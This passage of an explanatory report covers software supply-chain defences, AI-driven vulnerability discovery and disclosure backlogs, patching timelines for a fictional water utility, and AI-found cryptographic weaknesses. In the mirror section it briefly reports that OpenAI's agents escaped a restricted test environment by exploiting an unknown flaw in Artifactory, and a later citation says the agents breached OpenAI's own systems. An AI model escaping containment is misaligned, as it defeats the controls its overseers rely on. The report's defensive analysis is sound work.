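| Exact versions with hashes | Until the next update | Unless updated during the attack | Unless updated during the attack | Unless updated during the attack |
| Seven-day wait | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal mirror | No, unless it delays for weeks | Only if it delays or vets new versions | Only if it delays or vets new versions | Only if it delays or vets new versions |
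| Provenance check | Partly | Only if the project already signed its releases | Only if the project already signed its releases | No |
| Reproducible builds | Yes, if built from the public source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | No | Mostly | Probably | No |

An organisation that can adopt only two of these measures should probably pin exact versions and wait before installing new releases, because both are free settings in tools that developers already use.

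#### Fewer dependencies

Willison (2026) points out that anyone who can publish a package in the dependency tree is a possible way in for attackers. Removing a package removes the risk from the people who can publish it. SSH doesn't need xz Utils, for example, but some Linux distributions had modified SSH in a way that loaded the xz library indirectly. Servers without that modification were safe from the backdoor. However, a team that writes its own replacement for a package may introduce new flaws.

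#### Exact versions with hashes

A lock file records the exact version and a hash (a fingerprint) of every component a project uses, including transitive dependencies, so the installer can reject a file that has changed.

When the attack happened, 2,337 packages on PyPI depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. LiteLLM's own Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was unaffected because it used fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was latest.

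Specifying a version number without a hash gives less protection than specifying both. The attackers who compromised Trivy replaced many existing versions, so users who had chosen an old one could still receive malicious code. In July 2026, PyPI closed a similar gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison quotes.

Lock files protect the project that has them, but not people who install that project as a component of something else. They also only postpone the risk, because the project has to update eventually.

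#### A waiting period

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore versions less than, say, seven days old. Nesbitt (2026) recounts that the developer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that the malicious version was available for less than a week in eight. In the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library, researchers found the malicious versions after about three hours. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour wait would have been enough, but says the usual advice is a week. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, now waits three days by default.

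A waiting period protects only the computers that have the setting. OpenAI was still introducing it when the worm arrived in May, and the two infected computers did not have it yet.

Waiting to install new releases works less well if everyone does it, because some malware is found only after someone installs it. Companies like Socket examine new packages without waiting for victims, but the LiteLLM malware was found on a victim's computer. Attackers can also program malware to stay inactive until the waiting period ends. A one-week wait would not have stopped the xz Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

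Others object to the delay itself. John Strand, quoted by ReversingLabs, argues that delaying every new dependency would slow development and could itself create security problems. insanitybit (2025), a pseudonymous critic, prefers to assume that malicious code will sometimes run and to make sure that no program can both read secrets and send them out. Operators can restrict programs this way and still delay new dependencies, and the restriction also helps against attackers who wait out the delay.

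#### An internal mirror

A mirror is an organisation's own copy of the packages it uses, from which all its computers install. It lets the organisation delay new versions in one place, which protects even a laptop on which someone forgot to set the delay. A mirror that automatically fetches the newest version does not give this protection, and it may keep supplying a malicious version after the public collection has deleted it. CISA therefore told organisations to search their own repositories after the npm worm.

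The mirror is also a dependency with wide access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a restricted test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product for running mirrors.

#### Signed provenance

Provenance is signed evidence of where, how and from what source a software release was built. Many projects sign it with Sigstore, a free service. SLSA, a set of standards for software builds, has levels that describe how far to trust a release's provenance. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the provenance. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated so that they cannot affect one another or reach the signing key.

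The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance. The attackers got their code into TanStack's official build through storage shared between builds, then stole the build's identity and used it to publish the packages. The provenance correctly named the project and the build service, so a customer who checked it would have accepted the package. SLSA (2026) says that npm's provenance meets level 2, and that a level 3 build service would have blocked this attack. Both build runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could also have exposed them within minutes. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identified ten more malicious releases with valid provenance.

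Provenance would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack, because the attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI without using the official build. But LiteLLM adopted signed publishing only after the attack, so its customers had no reason to suspect unsigned releases. Checking for missing provenance works only for projects that normally publish it.

Jia Tan made the xz Utils release files by hand and hid part of a backdoor in them. Provenance from an official build would have prevented this, but a maintainer could have put the same code into the public source.

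#### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source always produces an identical file. Someone independent can then rebuild the package on their own computers and compare the results. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that LiteLLM's public source was clean while the published package was not. A comparison would therefore have revealed the difference. After the attack, the maintainers compared every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 in this way and found them all clean.

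Building xz Utils from the public source would have left the backdoor inactive, but building it from Jia Tan's release files would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Rebuilding can't detect malicious code in the public source. It also requires access to the source, which PLC makers rarely give customers.

#### Short-lived publishing credentials

Many maintainers publish with a token, a kind of password that may work for months. PyPI's Trusted Publishers instead gives the build service a new, short-lived credential for each release. A thief who copies a developer's files then finds no credential to publish with. This would have stopped much of the 2025 worm's spread.

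FutureSearch believes Trusted Publishers, which issues short-lived credentials, would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. It probably would have, but Trivy ran inside LiteLLM's build process, and malware inside a build can use a short-lived credential immediately, as the TanStack attackers did in May. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped Jia Tan, who had permission to publish.

### What the utility can ask for

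The fictional utility buys a finished monitoring server, so most of these controls are up to the maker. Before renewing the contract, the utility could ask whether the maker uses lock files with hashes, how long it waits before adopting a new component, who can publish an update, and whether one build can affect another.

The utility can still control when it installs the maker's releases. Trying each one on a test system first, as NIST advises for patches, might reveal malicious updates as well as faulty ones like CrowdStrike's. The SBOM can show whether a release contains a component that has just been compromised.

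### Waiting or patching

A delay gives other people time to discover a malicious release. But if the release fixes a known flaw, the delay also gives attackers more time to exploit it. PyPI recommends exempting security updates from the wait, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate do this by default. That is a good rule for most organisations, but it doesn't distinguish between flaws in isolated machines and flaws in machines on the public internet.

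An operator can instead decide one day at a time. Waiting another day is worthwhile if

chance the release is malicious × share of malicious releases caught that day × harm from installing one > chance an attacker exploits the known flaw that day × harm from the exploit

Suppose 100 in every million releases are malicious, and both kinds of attack do equal harm. Other people catch 60% of the malicious releases on the first day and another 20% over the next six days, and the rest take much longer. The 80% total matches Woodruff's eight in ten, but the other numbers are invented. Waiting one day then avoids 60 compromises per million releases, and each of the next six days avoids about 3 more.

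| What the release fixes | Chance of exploit per day, per million | Best wait | Best wait if exploits become ten times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| A flaw that attackers can reach only from inside the plant | 1 | 7 days | 1 day |
| A flaw in an office system, with no public exploit | 20 | 1 day | None |
| A flaw in an internet-facing system, with a public exploit | 1,000 | None | None |

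The last column shows how faster AI exploitation changes the decision. The wait for the office flaw drops from one day to none, because the daily risk rises from 20 to 200 per million, above the 60 that waiting would avoid. The wait for releases that fix no known flaw stays at seven days however fast attackers become. Most releases are probably of this kind, so faster exploitation is not a good reason to abandon waiting periods altogether.

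AI could also make malicious releases more common. If both risks rose tenfold, the best waits would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratio between the two risks. Better detection would help more. If AI scanners caught nearly all malicious releases within an hour or two, operators could cut the wait to a few hours. It isn't clear which of these changes is happening fastest. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that companies need automated patching, which makes sense for the bottom rows of the table but would be risky if applied to every new release.

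Attackers may try to disguise a malicious release as an urgent fix. Operators should therefore skip the waiting period only when an independent vulnerability database lists the flaw, not because the release notes mention security. Even then, they can install the release on one machine first and check its provenance.

An operator can also lower the exploit risk while it waits by switching off the vulnerable feature or disconnecting the system. For the monitoring server, the one-way gateway reduces the harm from a malicious update and from an exploited flaw by the same amount, so the best waiting time does not change.

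Utilities already wait far longer than a week to update controllers, so for these devices the rule is mostly a reason to update sooner, or to isolate the controller if they can't.

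## Finding and fixing flaws in shared software

Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and write a fix before operators can install it. One fix to a shared library can protect every product that contains the library, so AI companies and governments have put much of their effort into open-source code. AI models have become very good at finding flaws there, but the later steps still depend mostly on people, who are not keeping up.

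### How AI models find flaws

Most older scanning tools search code for patterns that often cause trouble. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, reads code more as a human reviewer would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* reports that the model works out how components interact and follows data from one file to another. For example, one file in a library might accept a message's stated length without checking it, and another might copy that many bytes. Each file may look fine alone, but together they let a false length expose or overwrite memory. A model that identifies this possible flaw can write a test input, run the program and check whether it crashes.

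A reproducible crash saves a project's maintainers time. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library. He called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better.

On the CyberGym benchmark, AI models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, as Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported.

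### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, some of them in power and water (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

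Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had these results:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (91%) |
| Flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62%) |
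| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a fix | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They reproduced each flaw, judged its severity and looked for an existing fix before anyone wrote to the maintainers. Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than it had estimated. Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request.

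Fixes existed for 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 99% of all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are a poor match for the 14%. A fairer comparison is between the May totals for all severities, which *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copied from Anthropic's site, and the November totals from Anthropic (2026).

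| All severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. That is consistent with Anthropic's admission in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

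### Why so few flaws have fixes

In May Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still early in the 90 days they get before a flaw becomes public. It also thought maintainers had made some fixes it didn't know about, because they do not always announce them. But it admitted it was adding work to an overloaded system. Several maintainers said they had no spare capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

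The 90 days no longer explain much, because by November every flaw reported before 22 May was more than five months old. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still lack one. Uncounted fixes and duplicate reports would lower that figure, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

A longer queue comes at an earlier stage, before the maintainers are told. In November, about 31,600 of the candidates were still waiting to be checked by anyone outside Anthropic. The security firms had checked roughly 6,000 in six months, so at that rate clearing the backlog would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that Anthropic added 11,813 candidates between 8 September and 2 November, or about 6,400 a month.

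Some flaws go unreported even after they are confirmed. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings but sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has lacked the capacity to report.

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls the result a "staggering failure". It traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that the flaws were unimportant or that people fixed them in time. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes because it used Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which seems to record fewer than the dashboard.

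VulnCheck's use of duplicates is weaker. The increase from 2 to 1,670 duplicates in the ledger mostly shows that the model had reported the same bugs repeatedly, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate there as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck treats the increase as evidence that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first.

### Sending reports without a human check

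In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings straight to projects that ask for them. Maintainers check the findings themselves, which removes the queue of findings awaiting review.

Whether it helps depends on how often the reports are right. Pogorelec reports that penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or repeated, and one was invalid. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a tool that moves data across the internet, rejected 19 of 34 findings as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

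Both results may be accurate. The testers looked only at findings the model rated serious, across 48 projects, while curl is a single project whose maintainers have their own view of what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic warns that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions, and a maintainer who receives 34 reports still has to read all of them.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports. That is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people, such as the fictional utility's volunteer-run logging library. Anthropic also considers OpenSSF's Criticality Score when it chooses projects, and that score tends to rate old, quiet libraries too low.

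### Shorter deadlines

According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 the company will publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and others after 45. Maintainers had asked for more time, but Anthropic is shortening the deadlines because different models can increasingly find the same bugs.

If there is a 1% chance each month that someone else finds the same flaw, the chance of rediscovery is 3% over 90 days and 1% over 30. If the monthly chance is 20%, the figures are 49% and 20%. Anthropic says that rediscovery is increasing but does not say how common it is. In one case, which VulnCheck noted in June, the firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

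A shorter disclosure deadline protects users only if the fix comes sooner. If the maintainers miss it, publication exposes the flaw to every attacker, when perhaps none of them knew about it before. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by sending a proposed patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch of reports. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for hard-to-deploy software such as critical infrastructure. That exception may not cover a logging library used in a waterworks, because the library's maintainers probably don't know it is used there.

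### The patch window, step by step

The table shows how the patch window is calculated for a flaw in the utility's logging library. The numbers are invented except for the 14 days, which matches Anthropic's average time for fixing a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average is probably too low, since it almost certainly excludes flaws that haven't been fixed.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
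|---|---|---|
| Somebody checks and reports the flaw | 30 | 5 |
| The maintainers write and publish a fix | 14 | 3 |
| The server's maker puts the fix into its product | 30 | 10 |
| The utility tests and installs the new version | 180 | 180 |
| **Whole window after discovery** | **254** | **198** |
| Attackers turn the published fix into an exploit | 30 | 1 |
| **Days on which attackers could use the flaw** | **180** | **189** |

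The time in the last row starts when the maintainers publish the fix, because anyone can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw. It equals the maker's time plus the utility's time, minus the time attackers need to write an exploit.

In this example, AI shortens the window by 56 days but leaves the utility exposed for nine days longer, because after publication it saves the maker 20 days and attackers 29. Checking and fixing the flaw faster doesn't shorten the exposure, because those steps finish before attackers know about the flaw.

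Those steps do help if attackers find the flaw on their own. If they find it on the same day as the defenders, they could use it for 224 days without AI and 197 days with it. In both cases the utility would gain far more by installing the fix faster. Installing it in 30 days instead of 180 would cut the exposed days in the AI column from 189 to 39, or from 197 to 47 if attackers had found the flaw themselves.

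### Why plants install patches slowly

Flaws in OT stay open for years partly because operators often cannot take the equipment offline, as Constantin notes. A water utility may have one planned shutdown a year, and its integrator may have to visit each pumping station in person to install updates. The manufacturer may withdraw support if the utility installs an unapproved update, or may no longer make updates.

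Hospitals have a similar problem. *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that critical security updates for hospital equipment take 491 days on average. Medical devices differ from pumps, but the figure suggests that 180 days is a plausible guess for a utility. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, expects faster discovery of flaws to lengthen the backlog for such operators.

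AI could shorten this step a little. A model could check whether the plant uses the vulnerable feature, draft a test plan, and compare the update with the plant's settings. Staff would still have to stop the pumps for an afternoon or drive to a pumping station.

It could be most useful in helping the utility decide which patches can wait. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) assumes that attackers exploit only about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck's figure of two out of 442 is about the same. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, and cheaper exploits could increase the share. Access reach is therefore a safer guide to which patches should come first.

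### Automated repair

From 2023 to August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that DARPA had planted and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted.

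AI companies now offer similar tools. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this patching was faster than in open-source projects mostly because companies own the code they are fixing. A company can approve a change to its own program the same day, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Many Glasswing partners also use the model to write patches and check new code before release.

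Better models alone will not remove that wait, because someone still has to decide whether to accept the patch. A patch can stop a crash without fixing its cause, or break a feature that the tests don't cover. If maintainers accepted AI-written patches without reading them, an attacker could also slip in a malicious one more easily. Still, a good patch takes less time to review than to write, and Johnson reports that Anthropic's long-term aim is to automate most checking and patching.

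### Rewriting C code in Rust

Some proposals would remove a whole class of flaws at once. In the programming language C, a program can write past the end of the memory it has set aside. Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* describes a small login program that reserves space for a short password. A longer password overwrites the neighbouring value that records whether the login succeeded. Rust, a newer language, is memory-safe, meaning that either the compiler rejects code that could write past the end of its memory or the program stops before doing so.

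Wallach, who manages DARPA's research on the subject, says memory errors account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows. They also make up about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities listed individually on Anthropic's dashboard, although most of the projects Anthropic scanned for it use C or C++.

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. IFP's proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to move 100 million lines of important open-source code to Rust before 2030 for about $100 million, or about $1 a line. AI would have to cut the cost a thousandfold, and the budget also has to cover testing and persuading people to switch.

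IFP estimates that rewriting this code would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, so each flaw costs $27,000 on average. If 70% of flaws are memory errors, the code would need to contain about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one per thousand lines, for the rewrite to save $2 billion. Old, neglected libraries might have that many flaws, but the code most worth rewriting may also be the code that people have checked most.

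DARPA's TRACTOR programme is developing tools to translate C into Rust. Six teams started work in June 2025 and have tested their tools on small, purpose-written programs. Wallach thought it was too early to say which approach was working best. Older translators produce Rust that keeps the unsafe parts of the C, while language models can write clean Rust, at least for short programs.

The harder problem is proving that the new program does the same job. One of Wallach's examples is a C program that greets the user by name and crashes if the user doesn't give one. A faithful translation would crash too, while a sensible one would print a greeting without a name. The old code is often the only description of what the program should do, and it may have few tests. A change in behaviour matters more in an industrial library than in an office program, because another machine may rely on the old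 behaviour.

Rust also leaves many flaws in place:

- Log4j is written in Java, which is already memory-safe, so rewriting the utility's similar library would not have prevented a flaw of that kind.
- One of the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. It let an attacker forge certificates because the library failed to check them properly, which was not a memory error.
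- A Rust program that stops safely has still stopped. Wallach mentions that one such stop led to an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025. In a waterworks, stopping may be the damage the attacker wanted.

Switching to memory-safe languages has worked where a company controls its own code and updates. Google cut memory errors from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, according to IFP. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the code that reads incoming data, because hand-written ones arguably cause 80% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. For industrial equipment, starting there seems better than rewriting everything, since a controller's network parser is the part an outsider can reach.

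### Paying for the last steps

Operation Patchlight, which IFP published on the same day as the Great Refactor, proposes $2.4 billion in funding over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would pay people to find and fix flaws in open-source code, including the labour of checking patches. The other $1 billion would go to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for small defenders. IFP also wants AI companies to provide at least $1 billion of free or cheap AI a year for five years.

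IFP argues for public money because no single user has much reason to pay for a repair that helps thousands of others. AI companies have since funded some of this work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's $1 billion commitment covers some small operators. But credits pay for computing, and Glasswing's results suggest that people's time is scarcer, so the part of Patchlight that would pay for labour is probably the most valuable.

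IFP's proposal for an assistant for every hospital or power plant comes closest to addressing the installation problem. The assistant would suggest changes to a plant's software so that a new patch does not break it. The idea is promising, but an engineer should test each change on a spare controller before the assistant changes a working one.

### Whether defenders win in the end

Anthropic hopes that AI will give defenders a "permanent advantage". The argument for this is good but incomplete. Developers can scan their code before releasing it and fix flaws before attackers can use them. A given program has a finite number of flaws, and repairing one stops every attacker from using it.

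Rediscovery offers a rough way to tell how close a program is to running out. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* flaws, with *c* in common, then

total flaws ≈ a × b ÷ c

If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 of those appear in both, the estimated total is about 200, of which 150 are known. If only five appear in both, the estimate is about 2,000, and the searches have found less than 10% of them. This method underestimates the total because some flaws are surely much harder to find than others. Still, frequent rediscovery would suggest that fewer flaws remain to be found, although it would also make flaws harder to keep secret.

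Several things could prevent that ending or delay it for a long time. Developers keep adding new code, much of it written by AI. Better models find flaws that earlier ones missed, as Mozilla's jump to 271 shows, so a clean scan can be trusted only until the next model comes out. Attackers can also learn from every published fix what is wrong with the copies that nobody has updated.

Anthropic also gave defenders only a short period of early access. In June, Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By November, the public could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, and the model had a perfect score on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had been the strongest model on that benchmark in May. By then, the great majority of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

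Defenders may well stay ahead of attackers on software like Firefox, which one organisation writes and which updates itself on most computers within days. Fixes reach a waterworks through volunteers, a manufacturer and an integrator, and its equipment may run for 20 years. If a controller's maker no longer issues updates, better bug-finding helps only attackers, and the utility has to isolate or replace the controller.

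## Cryptography as a shared dependency

When a supplier publishes a fix, the operator's equipment usually checks a digital signature to distinguish the real file from a forgery. Digital signatures are one use of public-key cryptography, in which each party has a private key that it keeps secret and a matching public key that it can give to anyone. Working out the private key from the public one should take more computing power than anybody has.

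Operators use the same technique in other places, often without noticing. When the fictional utility's integrator logs in remotely, its computer signs a message with a private key and the utility checks the signature. When a pumping station connects to the control room, they use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret and then encrypt their traffic with it. Browsers connect to websites in much the same way, using a protocol called TLS.

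### What a broken algorithm would open

Most of these systems use one of two families of algorithms. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produce it. Elliptic curve cryptography relies on a different problem and can use shorter keys. An operator with 50 suppliers may still depend on only these two families.

A maker can replace a stolen signing key, but if someone finds a quick way to calculate private keys, a new key of the same kind is just as weak. At the fictional utility, that person could pose as the integrator, the identity service or the maker of the monitoring server. The algorithm's access reach would be 24 out of 24 there, and about as high at every other utility that uses the algorithm.

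Forged signatures would also defeat several protections that the operator relies on against other attacks.

| Protection | If an attacker can forge signatures |
|---|---|
| Signed updates and firmware | Equipment installs the attacker's version |
| Signed provenance | A false release can carry valid evidence |
| Security keys for logging in | The attacker can log in as the key's owner |
| Allowlists that trust a publisher's signature | The attacker's programs run |
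| File hashes in a lock file | Still work for versions already recorded |
| Waiting periods for new releases | Still work |
| One-way gateways, key switches, float switches | Still work |

An attacker would not get into every system on the same day, though. They would have to calculate each private key separately, which might take a lot of computing power. They would then have to get the forged message to the equipment, so they couldn't use forged firmware against a controller they can't reach.

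### The announcements of late 2026

AI models had been making progress on cryptography for some months. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affects a system in use.

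On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret, and ML-DSA signs messages. One paper describes a better way for quantum computers to attack both standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

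On 2 December, NSA (2026) issued a separate and more serious warning. It urged the owners of national security systems, the US government's most sensitive networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

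Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery a day later. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was unrelated to the lattice papers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat. Both have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away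 to the first half of 2027.

### The RSA records

September's public factoring records came from engineering rather than new mathematics. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

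The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best published method is

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula is rough, but it gives an idea of how far the record is from the keys that most systems use.

| RSA key length | Work compared with 896 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | About a seventh | Record until September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 1 | Current public record |
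| 1,024 bits | About 30 times | Found in some old equipment |
| 2,048 bits | About 35 billion times | In common use |

Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Plants keep equipment for decades, so they are more likely than offices to still have such keys and should look for them first. The record is not evidence that 2,048-bit keys are in danger.

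### What nobody outside knows

Whitehouse declined to say which algorithms the undisclosed findings affect or whether exploiting them would take a quantum computer. How much the findings affect those algorithms is also not publicly known.

According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. That is reassuring for online banking, but it doesn't cover shorter keys or elliptic curves, and the findings could weaken RSA-2048 without breaking it. For example, a shortcut that let factoring take a million times less computation would still leave a 2,048-bit key about 35,000 times harder to factor than September's record.

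*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other experts say there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption, though they also want businesses to move quickly.

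Some people looked for clues in the NSA's accompanying guidance, which tells operators to remove several widely used algorithms. It is a poor source, because none of those algorithms was approved for national security systems anyway. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not call them broken or weakened.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else working from hints. The complaint is fair, since operators can't tell whether to replace RSA or elliptic curves first. But publishing the details would also help attackers, and the remedy is the same for both. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) likewise says that the steps don't change, however urgent the disclosure makes them.

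### A cryptographic inventory

The first step is to list where the operator uses cryptography. An SBOM helps only a little, because it may list a cryptographic library without showing which algorithm or key the product uses. Certificates, the files that tie a public key to its owner, state the algorithm, key length and expiry date. Passive monitoring can often detect the algorithms two machines choose when they connect. The operator usually has to ask the maker what cryptography a device's firmware uses.

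The fictional utility's list might look like this. The last column is an estimate of how long a change would take.

| Use | Algorithm and key length | Purpose | Must stay safe for | Who can change it | Years to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator's login | RSA, 2,048 bits | Proves who is connecting | One session | Utility and integrator | 1 |
| Links to pumping stations | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Keeps readings secret and commands genuine | Days | Utility, with new encryption devices | 2 |
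| Records sent to the billing service | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Keeps customer data secret | 10 years | Billing company | 2 |
| Monitoring server updates | RSA, 3,072 bits | Proves who made the update | 5 years | Server's maker | 3 |
| Controller firmware | RSA, 2,048 bits | Proves who made the firmware | 15 years | Nobody, until replacement | 15 |

### What to replace first

Secrets and signatures need different rules. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting it. A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca covers this case. The data is at risk if

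years it must stay secret + years to change the algorithm > years until someone can break the algorithm

A signature forged in 2035 can't affect a login that took place in 2026, so the first term doesn't apply to signatures. The system is at risk if replacing the algorithm takes longer than it stays secure.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old algorithms last another eight years. The billing records fail the test, because 10 + 2 is more than 8, and so does the controller firmware, because 15 is more than 8. If the algorithms last only two years, the server's updates also fail and the pumping station links are borderline. Nobody knows how long the algorithms will last, but the December announcements are a good reason to plan for a shorter time.

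The utility also has to consider how much damage an attack could do. Forged firmware could stop both pumping and dosing, so the controllers belong at the top of the list. An attacker with the integrator's login could do the same harm, and the login takes only a year to fix, so the utility should start on it now. Old pressure readings are useless to a thief, but a recorded maintenance session may contain passwords or a controller program, and plants change those slowly.

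### Running two algorithms at once

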